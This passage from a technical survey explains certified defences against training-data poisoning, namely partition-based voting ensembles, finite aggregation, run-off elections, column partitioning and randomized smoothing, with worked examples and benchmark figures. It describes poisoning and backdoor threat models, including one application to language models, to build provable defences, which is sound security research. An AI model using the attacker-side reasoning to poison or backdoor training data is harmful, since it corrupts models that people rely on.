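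Exchanging the two datasets also turns insertions into deletions. If an attacker can only insert examples, the clean data is the received data with some examples deleted, so the defender needs a guarantee against deletions from the received data. The distinction does not matter for the symmetric difference, which allows both insertions and deletions, but it can matter a great deal for narrower threat models. Suppose that each model in the ensemble of Jia and colleagues trains on 30 of 60,000 training examples, and that one class has at least 90% of the votes and every other class at most 10%. Their formulas then certify the prediction against about 3,130 deletions but only about 1,190 insertions.

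### A stable prediction can be wrong

A pointwise certificate proves that a prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. A filter that labels every email "legitimate" ignores its training data, so it has an unlimited radius on every input, including all the spam. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot such a constant classifier as a baseline. It is right on 50% of a balanced two-class test set and 10% of a balanced ten-class one, however many training labels the attacker flips. On CIFAR-10, their own classifier has a better guarantee than the baseline for up to 427 flips.

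A less extreme classifier can also be stable and wrong. If a classifier trained on the clean data would misclassify x, a certificate for that prediction proves only that the attacker cannot change the wrong prediction.

To guarantee the correct label, a defender has to assume something about how inputs and labels are related. Balcan and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "an email is spam if it has more than t links". The defender receives 1,000 emails, and the attacker has corrupted at most ten of them, so the true rule makes at most ten mistakes on them. If only the rules with t from four to seven make at most ten mistakes, the true rule must be one of these. They all label an email with 12 links "spam", so that label is guaranteed to be correct. They disagree about an email with five links,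 so the defender can't guarantee a label for it.

No other learner could do better on the email with five links. Any rule with at most ten mistakes might be the true one, since the attacker could have caused exactly those mistakes. Checking every rule would be slow for a larger class, so Balcan and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes. They add many copies of x to the data, all with the same label, run the algorithm, and repeat with the other label. The copies force each run to find the best rule that gives x the added label. If the best rule for one label makes more mistakes than the attacker could have caused, the other label must be correct.

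The assumption about the true rule is strong, because no simple rule labels every real email correctly. Balcan and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for the case where no rule in the class is perfect. The attacker can then cause a mistake on x only if every low-error rule in the class would make the same mistake. Stability requires no such assumption, and the certificates of Rosenfeld and colleagues hold for any data. Most certified defences therefore prove stability and use labelled test data to measure how often the stable predictions are correct.

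### Certified accuracy and median radius

The usual measure gives no credit for stable mistakes. The certified accuracy at r is

(number of test inputs with a correct prediction and a radius of at least r) ÷ (number of test inputs).

For example, suppose five test emails have radii of 0, 3, 8, 8 and 20, and the filter misclassifies only the last one. The certified accuracy is 80% at zero changes, 60% at three and 40% at eight. At nine it is zero, because the email with a radius of 20 is misclassified and so never counts. Wang and colleagues call this measure "certified fraction", as do Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues in *Run-Off Election* (2023).

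Levine and Feizi also report the median certified robustness, the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. This figure can be misleading when comparing defences. Their ensembles split the training data among several models that vote. On CIFAR-10, the median is nine changes with 50 models and five with 250, so the smaller ensemble looks more robust. But at 20 changes, Wang and colleagues found certified accuracy of 19.36% with 50 models and 34.01% with 250. With 1,000 models, accuracy is only 44.52% before any attack, so the median does not exist. For attacks of a particular size, the certified accuracy at that size is more useful than the median.

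A larger radius may also reflect a better proof rather than a more robust model. Wang and colleagues applied their own proof and one based on Levine and Feizi's argument to the same trained ensembles. For one CIFAR-10 ensemble, the new proof increased the radius for 37.92% of the test images, by an average of 1.18 changes. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues warn in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) that incomplete certificates are looser for some models than for others, which makes the models hard to compare. Exact certificates don't have this problem, but they are available for far fewer models.

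The unit matters as well. Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, while the symmetric difference counts it as two:

| Attack | Label flips | Count used by Jia and colleagues | Symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip ten labels | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Replace ten examples | not covered | 10 | 20 |
| Insert ten examples | not covered | 10 | 10 |
| Delete ten examples | not covered | 10 | 10 |

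The symmetric difference counts a replacement as one deletion and one insertion, so a radius of 100 covers only 50 replacements. It covers 100 if each replacement counts as one change. With the same votes, the ensemble that withstands 3,130 deletions or 1,190 insertions withstands about 1,010 replacements. Some certificates count changed values within examples. An MNIST example has 784 pixels and a label, so such a certificate must cover 785 changed values to cover one arbitrarily altered example. Certificates also differ in whether they include the limit itself. Rezaei and colleagues require the number of changes to be strictly below the certificate, so their certificate of nine is a radius of eight.

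Converting the units does not make different threat models equivalent. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report a best median of 392 label flips for one method and nine insertions or deletions for another. The gap comes mainly from whether the attacker has any control over the images, and little of it comes from counting a flip as two changes. A label-flipping attacker cannot alter the images, so the defender can safely use all 50,000 of them to learn general visual features before using any labels. If the attacker can insert images, those features cannot be trusted, and each model has to learn everything from its own small part of the data.

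### One attack on the whole test set

Certified accuracy evaluates each test input against its own worst attack. Levine and Feizi state that the attacker may use the whole budget separately on each input. But a defender usually trains a model once and uses it for every input, so Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to choose a single set of changes to the training data.

Suppose a test set consists of two spam emails that are too far apart to share any neighbours. Each has a lead of five votes in the neighbour-vote filter, and the attacker may insert five emails. Inserting five legitimate emails near either one would produce a tie and change its prediction, so neither prediction can be certified against five insertions, and the certified accuracy is 0%. Changing both predictions would take ten insertions, so any single attack leaves at least one correct and the accuracy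 never falls below 50%.

A collective certificate limits how many predictions one poisoned training set can change at once. Chen and colleagues derive such certificates for ensembles that vote. They make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker fully controls every model whose training data changes. In the simplest case each training example goes to only one model, so each insertion or deletion gives the attacker control of at most one. Suppose five models vote on three spam emails:

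| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | spam | spam | spam | legitimate | legitimate |
| Email B | legitimate | legitimate | spam | spam | spam |
| Email C | spam | spam | legitimate | spam | legitimate |

All three emails get three votes for "spam" and two for "legitimate", so an attacker who controls the right model can change any one of the predictions. The pointwise certified accuracy at one change is therefore zero. Controlling model 3 can change the predictions for A and B, but not for C, because model 3 already votes "legitimate" there. Controlling model 1 or 2 can change the predictions for A and C, model 4 those for B and C, and model 5 only that for B. No single change can alter all three predictions, so at least one of the three emails stays correctly classified.

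The same reasoning applies to any number of models and inputs. The attacker picks as many columns of the table as the budget allows and rewrites the votes in them. The certificate is the largest number of rows whose winner can change. With 50 models and 12 changes, there are about 10¹¹ ways to choose the columns. Chen and colleagues write the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and give it to a standard solver. The problem is NP-hard, so the solver may run out of time. It then still returns an upper bound on the attacker's best result, which is a valid but looser certificate.

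Another way to bound the damage is to divide the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the results. The sum is a valid bound because one attack on the whole test set cannot do more damage to any group than the worst attack on that group alone. Larger groups give a tighter bound but take longer to solve. With one input in each group, the attacker gets a separate attack for every input, so the bound equals the one from pointwise certificates.

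On Bank, a dataset of bank customers, Chen and colleagues used 20 models and allowed one insertion or deletion. The pointwise certificates left 401 of 10,000 predictions unprotected, while the collective certificate proved that no single attack could change more than 282. On CIFAR-10, they used 50 models and divided the test set into groups. The guaranteed accuracy rose as follows:

| Budget, as a share of the number of models | From pointwise certificates | From the collective certificate |
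|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.05% | 64.90% |
| 15% | 51.86% | 55.53% |
| 25% | 38.84% | 43.41% |

The gain in accuracy grows with the budget because more predictions become vulnerable, but it shrinks as a share of those vulnerable predictions. At a budget of 5%, the collective certificate guarantees that at least 26.8% of the correct predictions without a pointwise certificate survive any one attack. At 25%, the guarantee falls to 14.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations to choose from, so at least one of them is likely to change a large share of the vulnerable predictions.

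Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for a single insertion or deletion. Their method extends Levine and Feizi's by letting each example train several models, and they tested both. They reserve "certified accuracy" for the lowest accuracy under any one attack. For Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 50 models on CIFAR-10, the accuracy without poisoning is 70.15%, the certified fraction is 67.85% and the certified accuracy is 68.79%. Pointwise certificates therefore overstate the damage from one change by 0.94 percentage points. The gap was at most 0.96 points across their experiments, and zero on MNIST. They got these figures by checking every part of the data that the attacker could affect. For this ensemble, that takes 50 checks for one change but about 10¹⁰ for ten.

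The gap would be small for any budget if one change could alter most of the vulnerable predictions together. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed exact collective certificates for graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network partly by their connections. On a small social network of karate club members, flipping one training label could reduce a model's accuracy by 50%. But in most of the models they studied, further flips did little extra damage over a range of intermediate budgets. Summing pointwise certificates could not have established this pattern, because the sum can fall even when the accuracy under the worst single attack does not.

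A collective certificate does not identify which predictions will withstand an attack. Rezaei and colleagues note that the method of Chen and colleagues certifies the test accuracy without certifying any specific input. In the table of three emails, the attacker chooses which of A, B and C stays correctly classified. The operator of a spam filter may care mainly about how many emails the filter classifies correctly, but a loan applicant needs a certificate for their own application.

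## Training on separate partitions and taking a vote

The collective certificate for the table of three emails assumed that each training example affects only one model. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) builds an ensemble with this property and gives each prediction its own certified radius. The proof uses only the votes, so the base models can be neural networks of any design. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which vote on each piece of text they generate.

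### From votes to a radius

DPA needs a number of partitions k and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. It has three steps:

1. Put each training example t into the partition numbered h(t) mod k, the remainder after dividing h(t) by k.
2. Train one base model on each partition, with no random choices.
3. For a test input x, count the votes n_c for each class c and predict the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, predict the class with the lower number.

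For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 107,003 goes into partition 3.

If class c wins the vote, the certified radius is

ρ(x) = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of [ n_c′ + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term 1(c′ < c) is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. It is included because the class with the lower number wins a tie.

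For example, suppose 50 models give 30 votes to class 3, 14 to class 1 and six to other classes. Class 1 would win a tie, so its 14 votes count as 15, and the radius is

⌊(30 − 15) / 2⌋ = 7.

After seven changes, class 3 still leads by at least 23 votes to 21. An eighth change could produce a tie at 22 votes each, which class 1 wins. If the 14 votes had gone to class 5, class 3 would win the tie and the radius would be eight. A radius of seven covers seven insertions or deletions but only three altered examples, because altering an example counts as two changes.

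To prove the formula, let T be the training set that produced these votes and U any other training set with |T ⊖ U| ≤ ρ(x). A partition differs between T and U only if it contains one of the inserted or deleted examples. Each example belongs to one partition, so at most ρ(x) partitions differ. The others have the same contents, so training gives the same base models and they cast the same votes. In the worst case, all ρ(x) affected votes move from c to one rival c′, which reduces the lead of c by 2ρ(x). By the definition of ρ(x),

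2ρ(x) ≤ n_c − n_c′ − 1(c′ < c),

so c still has at least as many votes as c′, and at least one more if c′ would win a tie. This is true of every rival, so the prediction is still c.

The proof makes two worst-case assumptions. The first is that every change lands in a different partition, although 10,000 inserted examples would affect only one vote if they all hashed to the same partition. The second, which the collective certificate shares, is that one change gives the attacker full control of a base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace the second assumption with a separate certificate for each base model, and in one experiment they certify more label flips with ten partitions than with 1,000.

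### What each base model may depend on

The proof fails if one change can affect several partitions, so the hash must depend only on the example itself. Suppose the defender instead cut a list of 50,000 examples into 50 consecutive blocks of 1,000. An attacker who inserted one example at the top of the list would push the last example of each block into the next. All 50 blocks would change, so the attacker might control every vote.

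An attacker who knows the hash can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image to choose its partition. This does not weaken the certificate, which already allows for the worst choice of partitions, but poison aimed at the most useful partitions would do more damage in practice. To make this harder, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, multiply each pixel by a random weight, add up the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. With two such sums for each image, the chance that any two of 1.28 million images share a hash is about 10⁻¹⁷.

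Training must also be deterministic, or a base model whose partition the attacker never changed might vote differently after retraining. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seeds and sort the examples in each partition by pixel values, so that their original order has no effect. They use each partition's number as its seed, because models with different seeds make less similar mistakes. With 1,200 partitions on MNIST, different seeds gave 95.85% accuracy, compared with 95.33% when all models shared one seed.

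Small details of the code can break the separation between partitions. Neural networks usually train on rescaled pixel values. The program that Levine and Feizi adapted computed the scaling constants from the entire training set, so a single inserted image would have slightly changed the input to every base model. They fixed this by computing the constants separately for each partition.

The rule about the hash can be relaxed. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the theorem in which an example's partition may also depend on any data that the attacker cannot alter. They partition the connections of a network, such as the citations between scientific papers. They hash each connection using the features of the two papers it joins, which they assume the attacker cannot alter.

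### When the attacker can only flip labels

Levine and Feizi's second method, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), trains every base model on all the training images without their labels, plus the labels in its own partition. It can share the images because a label-flipping attacker cannot alter them. A flipped label still affects only one base model, so the same formula gives the radius, measured in label flips.

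Because the images can be trusted, the defender can also split them more evenly, by sorting them all and assigning them to the partitions in turn. Flipping labels doesn't change the order. The method would be unsafe against insertions, because one new image would move every later one to a different partition. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the even split raised the median certified robustness from 606 label flips to 645.

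Training k models on the full set of images would be slow, so the defender learns the visual features once and shares them. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi use SimCLR, which trains a network to give two distorted copies of the same image similar features. Each base model is then a linear classifier that learns to predict the labels in its partition from these features. With 50 labelled images each, these classifiers average 75.83% accuracy, compared with 23.20% for base models that learn everything from their 50 images.

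To tell handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi used 13,007 partitions with a single label in each. The images alone fall into two clusters, one mostly of ones and the other mostly of sevens, so the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which. The resulting classifier is 95.5% accurate, and all its correct predictions withstand 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set. Few tasks have classes that separate this clearly without labels.

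### How much of the training set the certificates cover

The table gives the median certified robustness of both methods. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Attack | Partitions | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 | 1.1% |
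| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 | 0.78% |
| GTSRB | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 0.051% |
| GTSRB | Label flips | 400 | 95.80% | 176 | 0.45% |

The label-flip results improved greatly on those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who certified half of the CIFAR-10 images against 175 flips and half of the MNIST images against fewer than 200. The results for insertions vary much more between datasets. Adding ten images to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 exceeds the certified limit for the median test image.

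The number of partitions explains most of this variation. Even if all k models agree, the radius cannot exceed k/2, so a large radius needs many models. But more partitions mean less data for each model:

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per base model | Average accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% |
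| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% |

The ensemble is more accurate than its members because correct votes all go to one class, while wrong votes are spread over several. But when the base models are weak, the winning class leads by only a few votes, so the certified radius is small. On MNIST, increasing the number of partitions from 1,200 to 3,000 raised the highest possible radius from 600 to 1,500, but the median only from 448 to 509.

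The limit of k/2 also restricts the share of the training set that a certificate can cover. If each base model needs s examples, a training set of n examples is enough for n/s partitions, and the radius is at most n/(2s). As a share of the training set, this is

1 / (2s).

A base model that needs 1,000 examples therefore limits the certificate to 0.05% of the data. A larger dataset raises the number of changes that the ensemble can withstand, but not this percentage. Replacing 40,000 of the 400 million image–text pairs in LAION-400M, for example, counts as 80,000 changes. An ensemble would need at least 160,000 models to certify any prediction against that many changes, and each model would train on only 2,500 pairs.

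The most direct way to get larger certificates is therefore to find base models that learn from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that partitioning is close to the best possible defence if the base models are as data-efficient as possible. It also tests a simple way to make them more data-efficient, by training each one on automatically distorted copies of its images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached about the same accuracy with half the data. Certified robustness doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy.

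Some datasets are too sparse to split. Gosch and colleagues tried to classify the papers in Cora-ML, a citation network with seven subject classes. With 281 partitions, each base model has four labels on average, too few to cover every class. Accuracy was already down to close to 40% with 80 partitions, compared with about 79% for a single model. Splitting the citations also fails, because beyond about 50 partitions hardly any paper is still connected to another, and the base models work no better than a model that ignores citations. The ensemble then has no advantage, since a model that ignores citations is already immune to poisoned ones.

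Gosch and colleagues get around this by having each base model add to the data in its own partition. The model predicts labels for unlabelled papers, adds its most confident predictions to the training data and trains again. It can predict missing citations in a similar way. One poisoned label may now lead to many wrong predictions, but they all stay inside one partition, so the radius formula still holds. The method improved the certificates against both kinds of poisoning on several datasets.

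### Overlapping subsets

DPA assumes that every changed example can take a vote away from the winner. Some changes can only affect models that already vote for the runner-up, but when each example trains a single model, the attacker can avoid those changes. Wang and colleagues' *finite aggregation* uses each example in several models, which makes such changes harder to avoid.

The defender splits the data into k × d small parts and sends each part to d of the k × d base models, with each model training on d parts. As in DPA, each base model trains on 1/k of the data, and a changed example affects 1/k of the models. Unlike in DPA, the defender knows which groups of d models an attacker can affect together, and how each group votes.

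Suppose the ensemble predicts c and the attacker wants c′. For each part j, add up the following over the d models that use it:

- 2 for a model that votes for c, because the attacker can take a vote from c and give it to c′;
- 1 for a model that votes for a third class, because the attacker can only add a vote to c′;
- 0 for a model that already votes for c′.

The total, w_j, is the most that a change in part j can reduce the lead of c over c′. The prediction withstands r changes if, for every rival c′,

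(sum of the r largest w_j) ≤ N_c − N_c′ − 1(c′ < c),

where N_c is the number of votes for c among all k × d models. With d = 1, this is essentially the DPA certificate.

For example, suppose a spam filter uses DPA with nine models, and six vote "spam" and three "legitimate". The lead is three, so two changes can reverse it, and the radius is one. With d = 3 there are 27 models, and if the proportions stay the same, 18 vote "spam" and nine "legitimate". Each email trains three models. If, for every email, two of those models vote "spam" and one votes "legitimate", each change reduces the lead of nine by at most four. "Spam" is still ahead after two changes, so the radius is two.

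The certificates improve most at moderate budgets. With 50 partitions on CIFAR-10 and d = 32, the certified accuracy at ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, but at 20 changes it rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. A prediction that withstands 20 changes must have nearly unanimous support, so almost every group consists entirely of models that vote for the winner, and knowing the groups improves the certificate very little. The largest gains were 4.77 percentage points on GTSRB and 3.05 on MNIST. Accuracy without an attack stays about the same because each base model trains on as much data as before. However, d = 32 requires training 1,600 models instead of 50.

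### A second round of voting

In a plurality vote, models that choose neither of the two leading classes don't affect which of those two wins. Rezaei and colleagues use these models by holding a run-off election. Each model is a neural network that gives every class a score. In the first round, each model votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

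In the earlier example, class 3 had 30 votes, class 1 had 14 and the other classes together had six. Suppose five of the six models that voted for other classes prefer class 3 to class 1. Class 3 then wins the run-off by 35 votes to 15. Ten votes must now change from class 3 to class 1 to produce a tie at 25, which class 1 would win. Eight changes were enough before.

Ten is only the answer for one route, and the attacker has others. They could knock class 3 out in the first round, which requires two rivals to overtake it. They could also lift a third class past class 1 into the run-off and have it beat class 3 there. Oddly, this last attack may involve taking votes away from the runner-up. The certificate has to cover every route. If w is the winner, define:

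- e(c′, c″): the number of changes needed for c′ and c″ both to overtake w in the first round;
- a(c′): the number needed for c′ to overtake the other finalist in the first round, which is zero if c′ is that finalist;
- b(c′): the number needed for c′ to overtake w in the second round.

An attack needs at least

min { min over pairs of e(c′, c″), min over c′ of max[ a(c′), b(c′) ] }

changes, and the radius is one less. The maximum appears because a class must both reach the run-off and win it. The same changes may help with both, so adding a and b together would overstate the attacker's difficulty.

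The values of a and b come from halving a lead, as in DPA. Calculating e takes more work, because the attacker has to divide the changes between two rivals. Moving one vote from w to c′ reduces the lead over c′ by two and the lead over c″ by one. If the leads are i and j, including any adjustment for ties, the number of changes is therefore

e[i, j] = 1 + min( e[i − 2, j − 1], e[i − 1, j − 2] ),

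and a computer can fill in a table of these values starting from the smallest leads. In the example, the two leads add up to at least 16 + 24 = 40. Each change reduces this total by at most three, so eliminating class 3 in the first round takes at least 14 changes. If no other class is preferred to class 3 by more than 15 models, a third class also needs at least ten changes to win the run-off. The radius is therefore nine, up from seven.

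The second round needs no extra training, so a run-off takes much less compute than finite aggregation. On CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, Rezaei and colleagues trained the base models for a run-off in about three hours on one graphics card, while finite aggregation with d = 16 took about 47. Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. The gains are largest for large poisoning budgets. For very small ones, the run-off can do slightly worse because it relies on the second-round votes of models that got the class wrong in the first round.

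Rezaei and colleagues also spent extra computation on the base models themselves. They trained d networks on each partition with different seeds and averaged their scores, so that each partition still casts one vote but a less erratic one. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50:

| Method | Networks trained | Certified accuracy at 10 changes | At 15 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
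| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Averaged networks with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Averaged networks with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

Most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from averaging, since the run-off adds at most 3.70 points to averaged networks on CIFAR-10. The last row may not be typical, because doubling d from 16 to 32 added almost nine points at ten changes here but only 0.09 points on GTSRB with the same number of partitions.

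### Splitting columns instead of rows

The guarantees for all these ensembles assume that an attacker can change only a limited number of training examples. In some systems, however, one compromised source can alter every example a little. A weather service, for instance, might collect temperature, pressure and humidity from separate sensors. An attacker who controls the humidity sensor can change the humidity value in every example, in which case DPA provides no guarantee.

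Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, solve this problem by partitioning the columns. In their method, *feature partition aggregation*, each base model trains on all the rows but uses only its own columns, in training and at test time. An altered column can affect only one base model, so the radius is again half the lead in votes, rounded down after the adjustment for ties. The radius is now a number of columns, and the attacker may change any number of values in each.

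The certificate also covers changes to the test input. If A is the set of columns that the attacker alters in the training data and B the set they alter in the test input, the prediction is safe as long as

|A ∪ B| ≤ r.

A feature that the attacker alters in both the training data and the test input counts only once. The guarantee therefore covers backdoor attacks whose trigger occupies at most r features, provided that the attacker plants it in the same features of the training data. DPA would need a separate certificate for the input with the trigger.

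Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. A temperature prediction on Weather counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction on Ames counts as correct if it is within 15%.

| Dataset | Features | Median certified features | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% |
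| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

The image results use a run-off, which raised the median on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so giving each base model pixels from all over the image, rather than choosing them at random, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points. For the two tables, no way of grouping the columns was consistently better than a random one.

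For comparison, Hammoudeh and Lowd ran randomized ablation, an existing defence that hides random features of the test input and covers only changes made at test time. Its best medians were ten pixels on both image datasets and one feature on both tables. It evaluates up to 100,000 versions of an input to certify one prediction, which took 5.4 seconds on CIFAR-10. Feature partition aggregation runs each base model once, which took 0.007 seconds. It was about ten times slower to train on CIFAR-10 with 115 base models, but faster on the tables, where the base models could be decision trees.

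A radius of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 allows the attacker to change 13 positions in all 50,000 training images, or 650,000 pixels in total. But replacing a single training image can change all 1,024 positions, which exceeds any radius the method can certify. The main theorem also assumes that the attacker does not change the labels. Feature partitioning therefore suits tables whose columns come from different suppliers, while DPA suits datasets whose rows come from different people.

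### Cost and accuracy on ImageNet

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are small by current standards. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, after shrinking each image to 64 × 64 pixels.

An ensemble of k full-width models could need k times as much computation as a single model. Wang and Feizi avoid this by using narrower base models, since each has less data to learn from. The computation in most layers of a neural network grows with the square of the layer's width, so dividing the width by √k cuts each base model's computation by a factor of about k. All k together should then need about as much computation as the original network.

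| | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy | Correct class among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.53% | 97.03% |
| DPA, k = 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 35.92% | 92.70% |
| DPA, k = 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 25.96% | 88.72% |
| DPA, k = 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.29% | 83.17% |

The ensembles trained faster than the single model because each training image passes through only one small network. Classification was slower because each test image must pass through all of them. With 16 partitions it took almost six times as long, partly because the final layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the network's width. The overhead would be smaller with fewer classes or a wider original network.

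The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. Three partitions can certify at most one insertion or deletion, and they reduced accuracy by 16.61 percentage points. Sixteen partitions can certify at most eight such changes to a dataset of more than a million images, and the ensemble was right less than a fifth of the time. The task in the last column of the table is much easier, and three partitions reduced accuracy on it by only 4.33 points. Partitioning may therefore be practical for large datasets with a few broad classes, even though it fails on fine distinctions between 1,000 classes.

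A defender can estimate the right number of partitions without training an ensemble. Wang and Feizi suggest training single models on ever smaller fractions of the data to find how many examples a base model needs for acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number. The estimate is slightly too low because voting improves on the accuracy of the individual models, but on ImageNet the improvement was at most about eight percentage points. A model trained on a third of the images was 32.88% accurate, and a vote of three such models was 35.92% accurate. About an hour of training was therefore enough to show that even three partitions were too many for this task.

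## Adding randomness to the training set

Partition voting limits an attacker's influence by giving each training example to only one model. A defender can instead randomise the training set many times, train on each version, and predict the class that results most often across the randomised sets. If the random changes are large enough relative to the attacker's, the most common prediction stays the same.

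This approach, known as randomized smoothing, began as a defence against evasion. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a test image and predict the class that a model most often gives to the noisy copies. They prove that small changes to the image cannot alter this prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that the theory holds for any function, not just a trained classifier, so they apply it to a function that takes a training set, trains a model on it and returns the prediction for a test input x.

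### Why small changes cannot reverse the vote

Suppose the operator of a spam filter flips each training label with probability q = 0.3 before training. Over the random flips, the trained filter classifies x as "spam" with probability 95% and as "legitimate" with probability 5%.

Now an attacker changes one label from "spam" to "legitimate" before the noise is added. After the noise, that label is "legitimate" with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the other labels behave as before. No noisy training set has become more than 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely, so the probability of the prediction "legitimate" is at most

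7/3 × 5% = 11.7%.

This holds for any training algorithm. With two flipped labels the limit is (7/3)² × 5% = 27.2%, so the prediction is still "spam". With three it is 63.5%, which is too high to guarantee that prediction.

A more careful calculation certifies more flips. The factor (7/3)³ applies only if all three labels come out as the attacker wants, and that happens in just 0.3³ = 2.7% of the noisy sets drawn from the original data. In the worst case, "legitimate" wins on all of these, which grow to 34.3%, and on another 2.3% that become 7/3 times as likely. Its probability is then

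34.3% + 5.4% = 39.7%.

The same calculation gives 46.8% for four flips and 57.3% for five, so the radius is four. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this is the worst case.

Such a guarantee is a black-box certificate because it uses only the models' outputs. No black-box certificate could cover a fifth flip here, since a training algorithm could predict "legitimate" on exactly the worst noisy sets. To certify more flips, the defender would need to know something about the training algorithm.

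### Flipping labels at random

The exact calculation can be expensive for a large training set, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a simpler formula that certifies about half as many flips. If the winning class has probability p and there are two classes, the prediction withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ log(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

For the spam filter, this gives a radius of two instead of four. The denominator is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one flip shifts the distribution of noisy labels. This divergence falls to zero as q approaches 0.5, where the noisy labels no longer depend on the originals. With q = 0.45, a 95% majority would certify 41 flips. But more noise makes the models worse, so the majority is likely to be smaller.

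Estimating p by training many models on noisy labels cannot certify many flips. With q = 0.3, certifying 500 flips requires p to be within about 10⁻¹⁴⁸ of 1. Even if 1,000 sampled models all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies only five flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear model fitted by least squares. With the labels written as 0 and 1, the model's score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels,

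score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights αᵢ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The defender can therefore compute them once, and random label flips turn the score into a sum of independent random terms.

A Chernoff bound then limits the probability that the score falls on the wrong side of 1/2. For any t > 0, the quantity e^(t(1/2 − score)) is at least 1 whenever the score is at most 1/2, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability of predicting class 0:

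P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) × E[e^(−tα₁y₁)] × … × E[e^(−tαₙyₙ)].

Each factor is an average over two cases, flipped and not flipped, and a computer can quickly find the t that gives the lowest bound. The product of thousands of factors can be as small as 10⁻¹⁴⁸, a number too small to establish by sampling models. The resulting certificate uses no random sampling and always holds.

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST-1-7, except for the undefended neural network, whose figures come from actual attacks. Its accuracy under the worst attack could be lower.

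| | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| q = 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| q = 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
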